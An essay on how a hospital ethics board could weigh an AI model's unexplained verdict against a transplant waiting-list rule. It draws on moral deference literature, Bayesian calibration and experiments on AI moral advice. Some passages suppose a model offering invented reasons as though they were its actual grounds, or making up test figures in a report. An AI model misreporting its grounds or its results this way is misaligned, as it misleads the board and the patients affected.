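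Peters also argues that a doctor may be certain of a diagnosis and have forgotten the reasons, but her intuition grew out of lessons and criticism that once made those reasons explicit. He thinks opaque machine learning has no such history. This point fits language models less well, because they have trained on many explicit moral arguments, and sometimes on written principles with reasons attached. But nobody can yet tell from a given verdict whether those arguments shaped it or whether it came from a cruder association.

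### Reasons invented for the occasion

The board cannot give the waiting patient the model's verdict as its reason for dropping the rule, but it can mention the verdict while deliberating. Rawls allowed citizens to bring religious and philosophical convictions into public debate as long as they supplied public reasons in due course, and there is no obvious reason to treat a model's verdict more strictly. The verdict can prompt the board to re-examine the rule, or perhaps count as evidence of a hidden fault, but the board must find a reason it can give the patient before it acts.

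This makes it tempting to ask the model for reasons and publish whatever it produces. Doing so is sometimes acceptable, because an invented reason can still be a good one. If the reason it produces is that a missed appointment is weak evidence about aftercare, the board can check this against the hospital's records.

It would be dishonest for the board to present the reason as the model's actual ground, because that would lend the reason the model's authority without any evidence that the model relied on it. It would also be dishonest for the board to give a reason it does not itself believe. Rawls's criterion of reciprocity requires officials to believe sincerely that the reasons they give are sufficient. If the members would vote the same way after someone refuted the published reason, because they trust the model, they have concealed their real reason from the patient.

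Both faults are easy to commit with a fluent model, because it can always supply another argument. *Explainability Through Systematicity* argues that even highly principled justifications are not enough if they do not fit together, and warns against an endlessly inventive AI that tells us, "If you don't like my principles, I have others." The patient cannot detect this from a single letter and would have to compare several decisions. She might find, for example, that the hospital objected to permanent removal from the transplant list and then approved permanent removal from the dialysis programme without explaining the difference.

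Peters's observation about people applies to the board's members, who can commit themselves to a reason in a way that no one has shown the model does. If they reject the original rule because a missed appointment is weak evidence about aftercare, they can publish that reason, apply it to the hospital's other rules, and answer for it when someone points out an exception. They don't yet have such a reason to publish for the repaired rule. If the model produces a fourth reason, they should ask whether they would stand by it in the next case before they send it to the patient.

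## Can an unexplained verdict count as evidence instead?

A reason why the repaired waiting-list rule is wrong would be a fact that makes it wrong, such as the permanence of removal. Evidence that such a reason exists can be anything more likely to occur if the rule is wrong than if it is sound. The model's verdict could be such evidence even though it provides the board with no reason it can give a patient.

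In a similar case from medicine, nurses in a neonatal intensive care unit could detect that babies were developing life-threatening infections before blood tests came back positive, but at first they could not describe how. The psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Gary Klein (2009) report in *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise* that researchers then went through particular incidents with the nurses and identified a range of cues. Some had not yet appeared in the medical literature, and a few were the opposite of the signs of infection in adults. A nurse's worry was evidence of infection even before she could explain it, and a doctor who ignored it for lack of an explanation might have started treatment too late.

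Reasons and evidence call for different responses. If permanence makes the rule wrong, the board can fix the rule by letting patients return to the list, but rewording its question until the model approves would leave the fault in place. Evidence also matters less once someone has found what it pointed to. Once the blood test comes back, the doctor relies on that, and the nurse's worry adds little. Likewise, suppose the board discovered that the model had been reacting to permanence, and decided after a proper argument that permanent removal is acceptable. The verdict would then lose most of its force, because the board would already have considered what caused it.

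### How much a flag is worth

The value of the verdict depends on how often the model flags rules that are wrong and how often it flags rules that are not. Suppose, with invented numbers, that before seeing the model's verdict the board thinks there is a 30 percent chance that the rule is wrong, and that the model flags 80 percent of the rules that careful review later finds wrong and 10 percent of those the review clears.

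Out of 1,000 such rules, 300 would be wrong and 700 sound. The model would flag 240 of the wrong ones and 70 of the sound ones, so 240 of its 310 flags would be correct, or about 77 percent. This is an application of Bayes' theorem:

chance the rule is wrong = (0.3 × 0.8) ÷ (0.3 × 0.8 + 0.7 × 0.1) ≈ 0.77.

| What the board learns | Wrong rules that fit | Sound rules that fit | Chance the rule is wrong |
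|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing yet | 300 | 700 | 30% |
| The model flags the rule | 240 | 70 | 77% |
| The model does not flag it | 60 | 630 | 9% |
| The model flags it, but flags 30% of sound rules | 240 | 210 | 53% |
| A second, independent judge with the original rates also flags it | 192 | 7 | 96% |
| That second judge clears it | 48 | 63 | 43% |
| A copy that makes the same errors also flags it | 240 | 70 | 77% |

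False alarms matter a great deal here. If the model caught every wrong rule instead of 80 percent of them, the probability that a flagged rule is wrong would rise only from 77 to 81 percent. Tripling the false alarm rate instead would lower it to 53 percent. A model that objected to nearly everything would catch nearly every bad rule, but its objections would be almost worthless as evidence. The hospital's model called the rule wrong in its original form and after every repair, so the board has some reason to suspect a high rate of false alarms.

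How much a flag should worry the board also depends on how likely a fault seemed beforehand. The board has already removed three faults, and might reasonably see only a 5 percent chance that another remains. A flag from the same model would then raise that chance to about 30 percent, which is enough to justify another look but hardly enough to condemn the rule.

A second opinion helps only to the extent that the second judge makes different mistakes. If the second judge repeated the first one's answer half the time and judged independently the other half, two flags would give about 85 percent. Different companies' models have learned from much of the same writing, and frontier models cite the same principles as one another far more often than people do. A board that consulted three of them should therefore not combine their verdicts as if they were independent.

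### Where the rates could come from

All these figures depend on what careful review later condemns, so 77 percent is the chance that careful review would condemn the rule. It is also the chance that the rule is wrong only if such reviews judge correctly, and Cummins's objection that nobody can calibrate moral intuition applies to reviewers as well as to models.

Kahneman and Klein assess an intuition less directly, by looking at how the person acquired it. Kahneman had spent much of his career showing how intuition goes wrong, while Klein had studied fire commanders who made good decisions without comparing options. They expected to disagree, but settled on two conditions for trusting an expert's intuition. The environment must be regular enough to provide valid cues, and the expert must have had an adequate opportunity to learn them. They accept Herbert Simon's description of skilled intuition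 as "nothing more and nothing less than recognition". A child, for example, recognises dogs by valid cues without being able to say what the cues are.

They do not count confidence as a sign of skill. People can't feel whether an intuition comes from experience or from a crude shortcut, and weak evidence can make them very sure if it all points the same way. So the board shouldn't give the verdict extra weight because the model expressed high confidence, unless its confidence has tracked its accuracy in the past.

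The two conditions help explain why some professions develop reliable judgment and others do not. A 1992 review by James Shanteau found expertise in chess masters, test pilots and livestock judges, but poor performance in stockbrokers, college admissions officers and court judges. Nurses and physicians were on both lists because they were skilled at some parts of their work but not others. Kahneman and Klein call this "fractionated expertise" and think it is the norm. A model's judgment could therefore be reliable about broken promises but not about rationing.

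Ethics may well satisfy the first condition. Humiliating someone for fun is almost always wrong, and most philosophers agree that a wrong act is wrong because of features someone could specify. If Dancy is right that the same feature can count for an act in one case and against it in another, the cues are more complicated and a learner needs more cases, but a language model has been trained on far more cases than any nurse has seen.

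Feedback is the greater difficulty. A nurse soon finds out whether the baby had an infection. A board that adopts an unjust rule may see more deaths or complaints, but it gets no direct feedback that the rule is unjust. A model gets plenty of feedback during training, but much of it is about which answer a person preferred. By Kahneman and Klein's standards, we should expect the model to become highly skilled at recognising what people approve of. That makes it skilled at recognising what is right only to the extent that people approve of the right things.

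Feedback can also be misleading. Kahneman and Klein describe an early twentieth-century physician who often sensed that particular patients on the ward were about to develop typhoid. He checked by feeling their tongues, without washing his hands between patients, and his predictions kept coming true because he was spreading the disease. A hospital could corrupt its model's record similarly. If reviewers know that the model has flagged a rule, they may look harder for faults in the rule and condemn it partly because of the flag. The hospital would then count this as a success for the model.

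### Grading a model against people

Researchers measure a judge's accuracy against a reference standard, which is the set of answers they treat as correct. In medicine the standard might be biopsy results, while in ethics it almost always consists of other people's judgments.

Suppose a panel of ethicists judges 100 rules and gets 15 of them wrong. If models are scored by how often they agree with the panel, a model that never made a mistake would score 85 percent, while a model that copied all the panel's judgments, including the mistakes, would score 100. No one could tell from a score of 85 whether a model was wiser than the panel or had copied all its mistakes and added 15 more.

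An early system called MedEthEx is a simple example of this limitation. According to *Moral disagreement and the limits of AI value alignment*, a medical ethicist trained it by working through scenarios such as a patient refusing treatment. For each possible response, the ethicist rated how strongly four duties were at stake, then picked the right response. The program searched for a procedure that would explain all these choices and applied it to new cases. It could not learn from two trainers who disagreed, so at best it would predict what one ethicist would advise. Ethicists disagree about cases, principles and whole theories, so even perfect predictions would not show that the right ethicist had trained it.

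A model can still be better than the people it learned from. Kahneman and Klein describe a 1970 study in which Lewis Goldberg asked 29 clinicians to diagnose patients as psychotic or neurotic from a personality test. Goldberg built a simple statistical model of each clinician's judgments. The models were almost always more accurate than the clinicians they imitated, because a person may judge the same information differently on different days and a formula doesn't. A language model trained on thousands of people's moral judgments could similarly average out their lapses. But Goldberg could show that the models were better only because he had 861 patients whose diagnoses had been settled independently of these clinicians. If he had graded the models by their agreement with the clinicians, he would have counted every improvement as an error.

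The problem has two partial solutions. A panel with plenty of time, good information and members who disagree can serve as a standard for judging hurried raters, and a model might match the panel's judgements more closely than the raters who trained it do. People can also recognise a good answer that they could not have found themselves. Kahneman and Klein mention that grand masters could see that Kasparov's moves were right when someone led them through the position. If ethicists changed their minds after a model pointed out a fault they had missed, that would be some evidence that its judgement was better than theirs. But an unexplained verdict doesn't identify the fault, so someone else has to find it before the ethicists can recognise it.

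Even if a model's judgments closely match people's, they may not give the board the rates it needs. Ohio State University's *Study Shows ChatGPT Cannot Reliably Mirror Human Moral Judgment* (2026) describes a study in which two older models and 940 people rated 60 situations. The models' ratings correlated highly with the people's average ratings, but differed clearly from them in 52 of the 60 situations. The models tended to rate bad acts as worse than people did, and good and neutral acts as better. So a model can rank acts in nearly the right order but draw the line between acceptable and wrong in a different place, which would change how often it raised a false alarm.

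### What ratings of moral advice measure

Several studies have asked people to compare a model's moral advice with a human's. The best-known, *AI language model rivals expert ethicist in perceived moral expertise* (Dillion, Mondal and colleagues, 2025), compared GPT-4o with the philosopher Kwame Anthony Appiah, who writes the advice column "The Ethicist" for *The New York Times*. The Decoder's *OpenAI's GPT-4o outperforms human experts in moral reasoning, study finds* reports that 900 participants rated advice on 50 dilemmas. They rated the model's advice as more morally correct, trustworthy, thoughtful and accurate than Appiah's, with no significant difference in nuance. A year earlier, in *Attributions toward artificial agents in a modified Moral Turing Test* (Aharoni, Fernandes and colleagues, 2024), 299 American adults rated moral evaluations by GPT-4 more highly than those by people,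 though they were not told which were which.

These findings do show how people receive moral advice, and today's much stronger models would presumably do at least as well. But Dillion and colleagues measured what participants thought of the advice, hence the word "perceived" in the title. The participants had no list of correct answers, and if they shared a moral mistake, advice that repeated it would have scored well. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, quoted by Scientific American, advised treating such investigations cautiously because the questions put to "The Ethicist" are so difficult.

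Style may account for some of the preference. *Stylistic Language Drives Perceived Moral Superiority of LLMs* makes this objection to the study by Aharoni and colleagues, whose human answers came from undergraduates. *Advice quality and source disclosure shape trust in AI-generated ethical advice* tried to address the objection by giving GPT-4 one of Appiah's replies to imitate. It also recruited people with knowledge and experience of ethical decisions. But the participants judged which advice was more useful, which doesn't establish that the advice was right.

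These studies have a more basic limitation for the hospital board. Participants rated passages of advice that included explanations they could follow and assess. The verdict on the repaired rule comes without an explanation, so there is almost nothing to rate. A model could write excellent moral explanations and still have a high rate of false alarms when it cannot explain its verdicts.

### Deferring to a moral expert

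Even if the board somehow obtained good rates, some philosophers think there would still be something wrong with relying on the model's verdict. Many people who happily defer to a doctor about a rash are uneasy deferring to anyone about right and wrong.

Howell (2012), in *Google Morals, Virtue, and the Asymmetry of Deference*, imagines a phone app that answers moral questions as reliably as a map app gives directions. Few people mind depending on a phone to find a restaurant, but someone who looks up whether to push a man off a footbridge seems to be missing something, though philosophers disagree about what.

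Hills (2013), in *Moral Testimony*, thinks people don't gain understanding from pure moral testimony, which is a moral claim made without reasons, such as "it is wrong to eat animals". Someone who understands why a thing is wrong can follow an explanation of it, give one in her own words, work out the verdict from the reasons, and do the same in similar cases. People acquire these abilities more by practice than by being told things. A board member who accepts that the rule is wrong because the model flagged it will have to ask again next month about the dialysis programme. Hills also thinks the board member would get less credit for doing the right thing. A shopkeeper who gives correct change only because someone told him it was right has acted rightly, but his action lacks moral worth because he did not respond to the reasons that made it right.

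Hills concedes that people can gain knowledge from moral testimony, and that children and some adults would do better to do as they are told. She discusses a case from Karen Jones in which a man called Peter sincerely opposes sexism but is bad at recognising it unless it is blatant. Jones thinks Peter should have believed the women who told him that certain men were sexist, even when he could not see why.

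The blog post *Testimony and moral understanding* (2013) agrees with Hills that understanding is better than bare knowledge, but denies that people would gain any understanding by ignoring reliable testimony. This seems right, since a board that disregarded a reliable flag would still not understand what was wrong with its rule, and would know less. *Moral Understanding as Knowing Right from Wrong* argues that moral understanding is simply the ability to know right from wrong, and that Hills therefore demands too much explanation. On that account, a judge who cannot explain their verdicts could still have moral understanding, but a board would not acquire that ability by relying on the judge.

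Howell thinks understanding is not all that matters. He gives the example of Ursula, who reliably does the right thing, has the right feelings and gives others good advice, but is poor at explaining any of it. Howell finds her admirable. He argues that a person who defers lacks the connection between her belief and the rest of her character. Someone who has been told that *Aida* is a great opera may believe it and still feel nothing when she hears it. Similarly, someone could learn from the app that suffering is bad and remain unmoved. Howell thinks deferring is often the right thing to do, and he locates the defect in the person rather than the act. Hills replies that a belief someone "just sees" to be true can be equally cut off from her feelings and other beliefs, and that trusting a reliable person may be the first step towards connecting them.

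Ursula is a weak precedent for the model, because Howell stipulates that she is reliable, which nobody can do for the model, and because he is describing what is good about being Ursula. His objection also fits a hospital board poorly, since the patients have a strong interest in the board adopting the right rule and less interest in its members' characters.

Another of Howell's distinctions is more useful to the board. A person might ask her priest to work out what follows from values she already holds, or she might take new values from him. Howell finds the second more troubling, and finds the first more troubling when she can't tell which of her values the priest is applying. An unexplained verdict leaves the board in an even worse position, because without knowing the grounds, its members can't tell whether the model is applying the hospital's own commitment to fairness with unusual care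 or a value that none of them would accept.

The main defence of deference comes from David Enoch, in *A defense of moral deference* (2014). As summarised in *Moral Deference*, his argument starts from a duty to minimise the risk of doing wrong, other things being equal. If deferring to an expert would lower that risk, it can be morally required. Fritz recounts Enoch's example in *What Pessimism about Moral Deference Means for Disagreement*. Enoch's emotions easily sway his judgment about whether to go to war, while a colleague judges more carefully. They have often disagreed at first, and over time Enoch has come round to the colleague's view. When they disagree about the next war, Enoch has good reason to think the colleague is more likely to be right.

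The example also suggests how a moral track record could begin. Enoch uses his own later, calmer judgment as the standard, so he doesn't need an independent way to detect unjust wars. But a persuasive colleague could change his mind without being right. A model that writes excellent arguments could easily gain a false track record this way, so the board would need to count only cases in which people changed their minds without having seen the model's verdict or arguments.

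Enoch's duty also gives the board only limited help, because other things are not equal. If wrongly keeping the rule and wrongly dropping it were equally bad, a 77 percent chance that the rule is wrong would favour dropping it. If wrongly dropping it were four times as bad, because organs would go to waste, the same chance would favour keeping it. Someone has to judge how bad each mistake would be, and that is itself a moral judgment.

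The plausible objections to deference don't prevent the board from treating the verdict as evidence. Fritz points out that a person who discovers a moral disagreement can do three things: become less confident, suspend judgment, or switch to the other person's belief. Only switching is deference. Even if it is wrong to hold a moral belief on someone else's word, it doesn't follow that it is wrong to hold one's own belief less firmly. In the invented example, the board began 70 percent confident that the rule was sound. If the model often raises false alarms, its verdict lowers that confidence to 47 percent, and the board should suspend judgment and look again. If the board's confidence fell to 23 percent, it would be under pressure to switch, and the objections of Hills and Howell would begin to matter.

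Jones and Schroeter (2014) argue that people who trust themselves too much and refuse to accept any moral reasons secondhand can derail their deliberation with others. A board member who gave no weight to anything she couldn't reconstruct for herself would often have to ignore the nurse on the board who says a policy humiliates patients.

### Whether a machine can testify

This section has so far treated the model like a human adviser. Sparrow and Flenady (2025) argue in *The Testimony Gap* that a model cannot fill that role. They rely on the American philosopher Robert Brandom, who holds that asserting something means committing oneself to defend it with reasons, accept what follows from it and act accordingly. On this view, a two-year-old who announces that the house is on fire, with no idea that this is a reason to run, has not really made the claim. Sparrow and Flenady add that nobody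 can hold a machine responsible for what it does. They conclude that a machine cannot assert anything, so its outputs are not testimony and give no reason for belief by themselves. The outputs are "evidentially worthless" unless a human being vouches for them.

They say that most people already accept that machines cannot be responsible. Their own defence of this claim ties responsibility to having a face and body in which others could recognise remorse, and they acknowledge that this is more contentious. But someone who rejects that defence can still accept that nobody today knows how to hold a language model to what it says.

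The natural reply is that evidence need not be testimony, and another of Brandom's examples supports it. A parrot is trained to squawk "That is red!" at red things, and does so reliably. Brandom denies that the parrot is making a claim, but he allows people to infer from the squawk that something red is present, as they could from a photocell. The board's calculation likewise uses only the rates at which flags accompany wrong and sound rules, so it would work just as well if the flags came from a parrot.

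Sparrow and Flenady can accept most of this. They agree that a person may form beliefs by observing a machine's outputs over time, and they hold that person responsible for doing so. They do not always require an explanation of how the machine works. It may be enough that someone whose judgment is respected by peers has observed that the machine is reliable. Their argument therefore allows the verdict to count as evidence, provided that somebody answers for the rates. If the rule turns out to have been sound, "the machine said so" may excuse a board member but does not justify the decision. A member who cannot check the model should not have to answer for it, and a hospital that made a junior ethicist sign off the model's verdicts would be treating that person unfairly.

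### Weighing the verdict with everything else

Once someone has vouched for the model, the board still has to decide how to combine its verdict with the members' own views. Lange (2025), in *Epistemic Deference to AI*, discusses this question for expert fields in general, such as medical imaging, rather than for ethics in particular. He considers the view that a person should replace her own reasons with the output of a sufficiently reliable system. The argument is that if the system is right more often than she is, adjusting its output based on her own opinion will tend to make the result less accurate.

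Lange rejects this view for AI. A good record can persuade people that a system has already taken their reasons into account when it hasn't. A system that also shapes what people read can become very hard to question. And a doctor who replaces her own reasoning with an output that comes without reasons has nothing left to reason from. He therefore thinks an AI output should be one contribution to a person's total evidence. In practice, people should defer to a system with an established advantage unless one of four things is true:

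- The question lies outside the field in which people have validated the system.
- There are signs of bias or recurring errors.
- A comparably reliable person or system disagrees.
- The person has reasons of her own that the system plausibly did not consider.

The hospital's model falls at the first of these, since nobody has validated it on transplant rules. Lange expects few current systems to qualify.

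Someone who favours replacement could answer that people are bad at combining evidence, and would do better to follow the more reliable source than to adjust its verdict. Experiments on how people take AI advice give this some support. But even if people weigh their own evidence badly, it may still be useful. If a board member knows that the hospital's appointment letters went to the wrong addresses last year, and this was not in the model's data, ignoring it would make the board's judgment worse, however good the model was.

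Lange's four conditions are cruder than the principle behind them. They cover when to defer and when to withhold deference, while weighing the total evidence also allows for degrees of deference in between. If a second, equally good judge disagrees with the first, the board should withhold or reconsider its deference under his third condition. In the invented example, that disagreement would lower the chance that the rule is wrong from 77 to 43 percent, which is still higher than the 30 percent the board started with.

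An unexplained verdict is also harder to weigh, because the board has no stated reasons to check for whether the model has already taken account of its members' worries. If a member dislikes permanent removal and the model flagged the rule for the same reason, counting both as separate evidence counts the same thing twice. The board can at least write down its own estimate before it looks at the model's answer, and avoid mentioning its worries in the question.

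### A record the public could examine

The waiting patient may deny that anyone can score a moral verdict. To persuade her, the hospital would need a record she could accept without taking the scoring on trust.

Some proposed tests would not show whether an AI system's unexplained moral verdicts are reliable. In *We Should Hand Off To Morally Reflective AIs*, Bentham's Bulldog (2026) argues that people should eventually leave most high-stakes decisions to AI systems that reflect on moral questions. The blogger wants people to test these systems first, for example by asking professional philosophers whether the systems are better at philosophy than the best humans, and by letting the systems make lower-stakes decisions such as running a company. A company's profits would show very little about whether the system running it can recognise an unjust rule. Philosophers' opinions are more relevant,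 but relying on them would make human judgment the standard. Bentham's Bulldog expects good systems to hold some moral views that people don't, and a test of agreement with people would count all of those views as mistakes.

A better record would consist of faults that people could inspect. The hospital could give the model many real rules from different institutions, seal its verdicts, and send every rule to reviewers who had not seen those verdicts. The reviewers would have to include patients as well as staff, and people with different moral and religious outlooks. They would state what was wrong with each rule they condemned. They would need to review the rules the model cleared as well as those it flagged, because otherwise no one could calculate how many faults it missed.

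The hospital would then publish the cases as well as the percentages. If the model had flagged 31 rules and the reviewers had found faults in 24 of them, the patient could read all 24 cases and decide whether the faults were real, without having to believe in moral experts or a science of ethics. If she agreed about nearly all of them, she would have a reason by her own standards to take the next flag seriously. Someone with a different outlook might recognise faults in only 12, and a flag would be much weaker evidence for him. A public body could reasonably rely on the part of the record that people with opposing outlooks all accepted.

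The record would have to be long. Suppose the reviewers condemned 30 rules out of 100, and the model had flagged 24 of those and 7 of the 70 they cleared. These match the invented rates exactly, but with so few cases the model's true detection rate for bad rules could easily be as low as 63 percent, and its false alarm rate as high as 19 percent. At those rates, a flag would raise the chance that a rule is wrong to a little under 60 percent instead of 77. The hospital would also need separate figures for different kinds of rule, because expertise in one kind of case often doesn't extend to another, and it would have to start a new record whenever the developer changed the model. Since some models change their verdicts when only the format of the question changes, the figures would hold only for questions asked in the same way.

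Above all, it should keep separate figures for verdicts that the model could not explain. A model might do well overall because most of its objections rest on familiar grounds that it can state, but do badly on those it cannot explain. The relevant cases would be those in which its stated reasons had failed, as they did for the repaired rule, and the figures would show how often reviewers later found another fault.

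Such a record cannot show whether the model is right when its verdict depends on a distinction for which people have no concept, however many cases the record includes. The reviewers would find no fault they could state and would count the flag as a false alarm. The hospital could argue that a model with an excellent record on faults people can recognise is probably right about some that they cannot, but the record contains no cases of that kind to support this.

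A good record for the model could give the public an acceptable reason to let the board delay the rule and search it for a fault, but not to let the board drop the rule for good without finding one. The search would also produce evidence. Suppose the model's flag has raised the chance that the rule is wrong to 77 percent, and the board spends a month on a search that would uncover 80 percent of the faults a full review could find. If the board finds nothing, the chance falls to about 41 percent.

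## How should an AI report a moral judgment it cannot justify?

A report on an unexplained judgment should tell the board what the model judged without giving that judgment more influence than it deserves. Experiments on moral advice suggest that the lack of reasons does not limit this influence automatically, because people may be swayed by advice even when it comes without an argument.

### How much reasons add to advice

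*People defer to AI moral advice, but not blindly* (Landes, Francis and Everett, 2026) reports three studies in Britain that used everyday dilemmas. In one dilemma, someone has agreed to sell an old laptop to an uncle for $200, then learns it would sell for $300 online. Participants marked what the person should do on a 100-point slider from the selfish option to the generous one.

In the first study, 189 people read either selfish or generous advice written by GPT-4o. Those who read the selfish advice answered about 13 points more selfishly than those who read the generous advice. Some participants thought the advice came from ChatGPT, and others thought it came from a philosopher with a doctorate. Participants rated the philosopher as more reliable, but the supposed source made no detectable difference to how much the advice influenced their answers.

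In the second study, 490 people answered a dilemma and then tried an "AdviceAI" that the researchers had set up to be either helpful or useless. When one participant asked about teammates who did no work, the useless version recommended daily interpretive dance and potted plants. Both versions then gave the same sensible advice about the dilemma, and participants answered it again. Their answers changed by 18.5 points on average. Participants rated the useless version much lower, but the researchers again found no detectable difference in how much the two versions' advice changed their answers.

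The third study varied the reasons. All 663 participants received advice to take the selfish option.

| What came with the recommendation | Average change in answers |
|---|---|
| Good reasons, such as what the extra $100 could pay for | About 10 points towards the advice |
| No reasons, only a restatement of the dilemma | 7 points towards the advice |
| Absurd reasons, such as that laptops become sentient and resent a low price | 7 points away from the advice |

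The first figure is calculated from averages in the paper. The gap between good reasons and no reasons was not statistically significant, though the study could have missed a small benefit from good reasons. The gap between no reasons and absurd ones was a medium-sized effect by convention (partial eta squared of 0.09). Landes and colleagues had not predicted that absurd reasons would backfire, so they advise caution about that result.

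They conclude that people follow a recommendation because the model made it, as long as nothing in it looks obviously wrong. That may be too strong, because anyone can see the argument for taking an extra $100. A person who changes her mind after an unexplained recommendation may be giving more weight to a reason she already had. The hospital board's members don't already have such a reason for their repaired rule, so an unexplained verdict might persuade them less.

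The same doubt applies to a larger experiment. In *ChatGPT's advice drives moral judgments with or without justification*, Krügel, Ostermaier and Uhl (2025) asked 1,269 Americans whether it is right to push a stranger off a bridge to stop a trolley that will otherwise kill five people. Each participant first read advice for or against pushing him, with or without an argument, from either ChatGPT or an unnamed "moral advisor". The table shows how many then thought it right to push him.

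| Advice | With an argument | Without an argument |
|---|---|---|
| Moral adviser says push | 75% | 78% |
| ChatGPT says push | 70% | 77% |
| Moral adviser says don't push | 18% | 19% |
| ChatGPT says don't push | 27% | 23% |

The argument made no significant difference in any row. *Justification optional* (2026), a preregistered study by Krügel and colleagues, tentatively suggests that this is because people facing a dilemma welcome any way out of it.

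Participants found advice more plausible when it came with an argument, but they followed it no more often. Among those who followed the advice, people who thought it came from ChatGPT rated the adviser as less authoritative but the advice as more plausible, although the text was the same. Krügel and colleagues think these people took the advice first and credited the argument afterwards because they could not credit the source. They reject the alternative explanation, that people followed ChatGPT because they found its advice plausible, since they had assigned participants to the two sources at random. But this comparison covers only people who followed the advice, and random assignment does not ensure that the followers of each source are alike. People who doubted ChatGPT's authority may have followed its advice only if they found the text convincing.

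Telling people that a judgment came from an AI may not reduce its influence. For *A moral Turing test*, Garcia, Qian and Palminteri (2026) collected answers to 60 scenarios from people and from two GPT-3.5 models, then asked new participants to guess whether a person or an AI had written each answer and to say whether they agreed with it. The experiments involved 230 people in all. The new participants identified the author correctly 64 percent of the time for one model's set of answers and 71 percent for the other's. They agreed less with answers they believed an AI had written, whether or not one had, but in the most emotionally difficult dilemmas they agreed more with the models' answers than with people's.

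That could reflect a bias against AI, or some participants may have guessed that the author was an AI because they disliked the answer. In the other two experiments, the researchers decided which label people saw, and it had no detectable effect on persuasion.

### Are board members harder to sway?

Hospital board members are likely to be more careful than the participants in these studies, who judged invented cases that had no consequences for them. The bridge experiment took about five minutes. Board members have colleagues to argue with and patients to answer to, and they can question the model again.

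Real committees often fall short of that picture. Sinnott-Armstrong and Skorburg (2021), in *How AI Can Aid Bioethics*, write that members of hospital ethics committees rarely have time to review all the information, often meet too briefly for everyone to speak, and may listen to some colleagues more than others. They describe a worse setting, in which a surgeon was woken at three in the morning and had a few minutes to choose which patient would get a kidney. The surgeon's position is closer to that of the experiments' participants, except that a life depended on the answer. Landes and colleagues think people may defer even more in medical ethics, because the cases are complicated and the outcomes uncertain.

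Evidence from more realistic settings is mixed. *Robots in the moral loop*, a field study of ethical decisions in the military, found that robots influenced moral judgments as effectively as human advisers did, even after people had worked with the robots for a long time. But people often moved back towards their original preferences when they received other input. In the experiment Buijsman describes, professional recruiters' expertise did not prevent them from using an AI system badly.

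None of these studies tested an ethics board, and none tested advice that came with a statement that its grounds are unknown. Such a statement might make readers more careful, or it might make them trust the model more. Until researchers test this, a hospital should assume that a verdict without reasons will sway its board, and should limit that influence through its procedures.

### Four policies

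The hospital could adopt any of four policies for verdicts like the one on the repaired rule.

| Policy | Honesty | Information lost | Risk of undue influence | What the board could tell patients |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Say nothing | Misleading if the board asked for objections | The whole verdict | None | Only reasons it found without the model |
| Give the verdict with plausible reasons | Dishonest if the reasons appear as the model's grounds | The fact that the grounds are unknown | High and hard to notice | The reasons, if they apply to the repaired rule |
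| Give the verdict and say that its grounds are unknown | Honest if tests support the statement | Little | Substantial, but visible | Why it paused the rule, not why it dropped it |
| Use the verdict only to start a search for reasons | Honest if the hospital discloses the practice | The verdict, if the search fails | Low | Any reason the search finds |

Saying nothing is a better option than the table suggests. Nobody can defer to a verdict they never see, and many careful people also keep quiet about objections they cannot support. But withholding objections makes the model's silence less informative. In the earlier invented example, a rule that the model did not flag had a 9 percent chance of being wrong. If the model withheld a third of its flags because it could not explain them, that chance would roughly double, to about 18 percent, and a board that did not know flags were being withheld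 would be too confident in the rules the model did not flag.

Chatbots usually follow the second policy when they answer moral questions. It may not persuade people much more than a bare verdict, but it can change what they believe about their own decision. In the laptop study, participants who read good reasons were more likely to say the reasons had made them rethink their answer, although their answers had moved no further than those of people who read none. A board in that position would sincerely tell patients that an argument had convinced it, when a bare recommendation might have moved it just as far.

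The model can still offer arguments if it presents them separately from its verdict. A statement such as "Here are three considerations against the rule, but they may not be what led to my verdict" is honest, and the board can examine each consideration on its merits.

Under the fourth policy, a member of staff would receive the verdict and investigate, and the board would see only what the investigation found. This protects the board best, but it discards evidence, because a verdict from a model with a good record should leave some doubt about a rule even after a short search finds nothing wrong. The search may also be one-sided, since a person who looks for faults in a rule will usually find some.

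The best arrangement combines the third and fourth policies. Staff receive the verdict and test it while the board members write down their own views of the rule. The board then reads a report containing the verdict, the test results and a statement that nobody knows the verdict's grounds. This lets the board use the verdict as evidence and gives members a record of what they thought before seeing it.

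### A report on the waiting-list rule

Such a report might read as follows. All its figures are invented.

> The model called the repaired waiting-list rule wrong in 93 of 100 separate conversations. The reasons it gave do not apply to the repaired rule, and neither the model nor the hospital's staff can identify the basis for this verdict. The model put its confidence at 90 percent, but the board should disregard this figure because the model's stated confidence did not track its accuracy in past trials. Staff tried 22 changes, all listed in the appendix. Free transport, better evidence that missed appointments predict failed transplants, and a hearing for every patient made almost no difference, separately or together. Reversing the order of the facts made no difference, nor did asking whether the hospital must keep these patients on the list instead of whether it may remove them. The verdict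 does change in some similar cases. If removed patients can regain their old place, the model calls the rule wrong in 38 of 100 conversations, compared with 89 if they can rejoin only at the bottom of the list. In a trial on 100 other rules, the model flagged 24 of the 30 that reviewers condemned and 7 of the 70 that they cleared. In nine of those 31 cases the model's stated reasons had failed, as they have here, and reviewers found a fault in five of the nine, but nine cases are too few to give a reliable rate. The board may use this report to decide whether to examine the rule again, but should not give it to patients as a reason for dropping the rule.

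Hospital staff would have to write most of this report. A model answering in one conversation has no access to the other 99, and if asked to write the whole report, it might make up the figures or claim that a feature did not matter when nobody had checked. The model should supply only the verdict and its stated confidence, and staff should take everything else from the test records.

Readers could easily mistake two figures in the report for measures of accuracy. The count of 93 out of 100 shows only that the model answers consistently, and a model with a fixed prejudice might reach 100. The model's stated confidence is worth including, along with the reasons not to trust it, because the board would probably ask for it and might otherwise rely on it.

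Staff also have to list every change they tried. If they tried 200 changes and reported only the two that moved the verdict most, both effects could be due to chance.

### Turning a verdict into a reason

Comparing cases is the most promising way to learn what a verdict depends on. Sinnott-Armstrong and Skorburg propose using it to study people's judgments about who should get a kidney. They would ask many people which features of a patient should and should not matter, then construct pairs of patients in which those features conflict, with one feature favouring the first patient and two others favouring the second. Participants would choose who should get the kidney. They could also choose to flip a coin, which would show what differences they consider too small to matter. Given enough of these choices, a computer can estimate which features influence each person and how the features interact.

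The researchers prefer this to asking people directly because people seem better at naming relevant features than at saying how much weight those features should have. They also want to separate features that usually occur together. For example, people could favour younger patients because of age itself or because younger patients have longer to live. Varying life expectancy independently of age would show which matters to them.

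The waiting-list rule has a similar ambiguity. A patient who regains her old place gets back both a place on the list and credit for the time she has already waited. Permanence seemed to explain the board's finding that letting patients regain their old place changed the verdict, but the credit could also explain it. Staff can separate the two by testing cases where patients get back both, only the place, only the credit, or neither.

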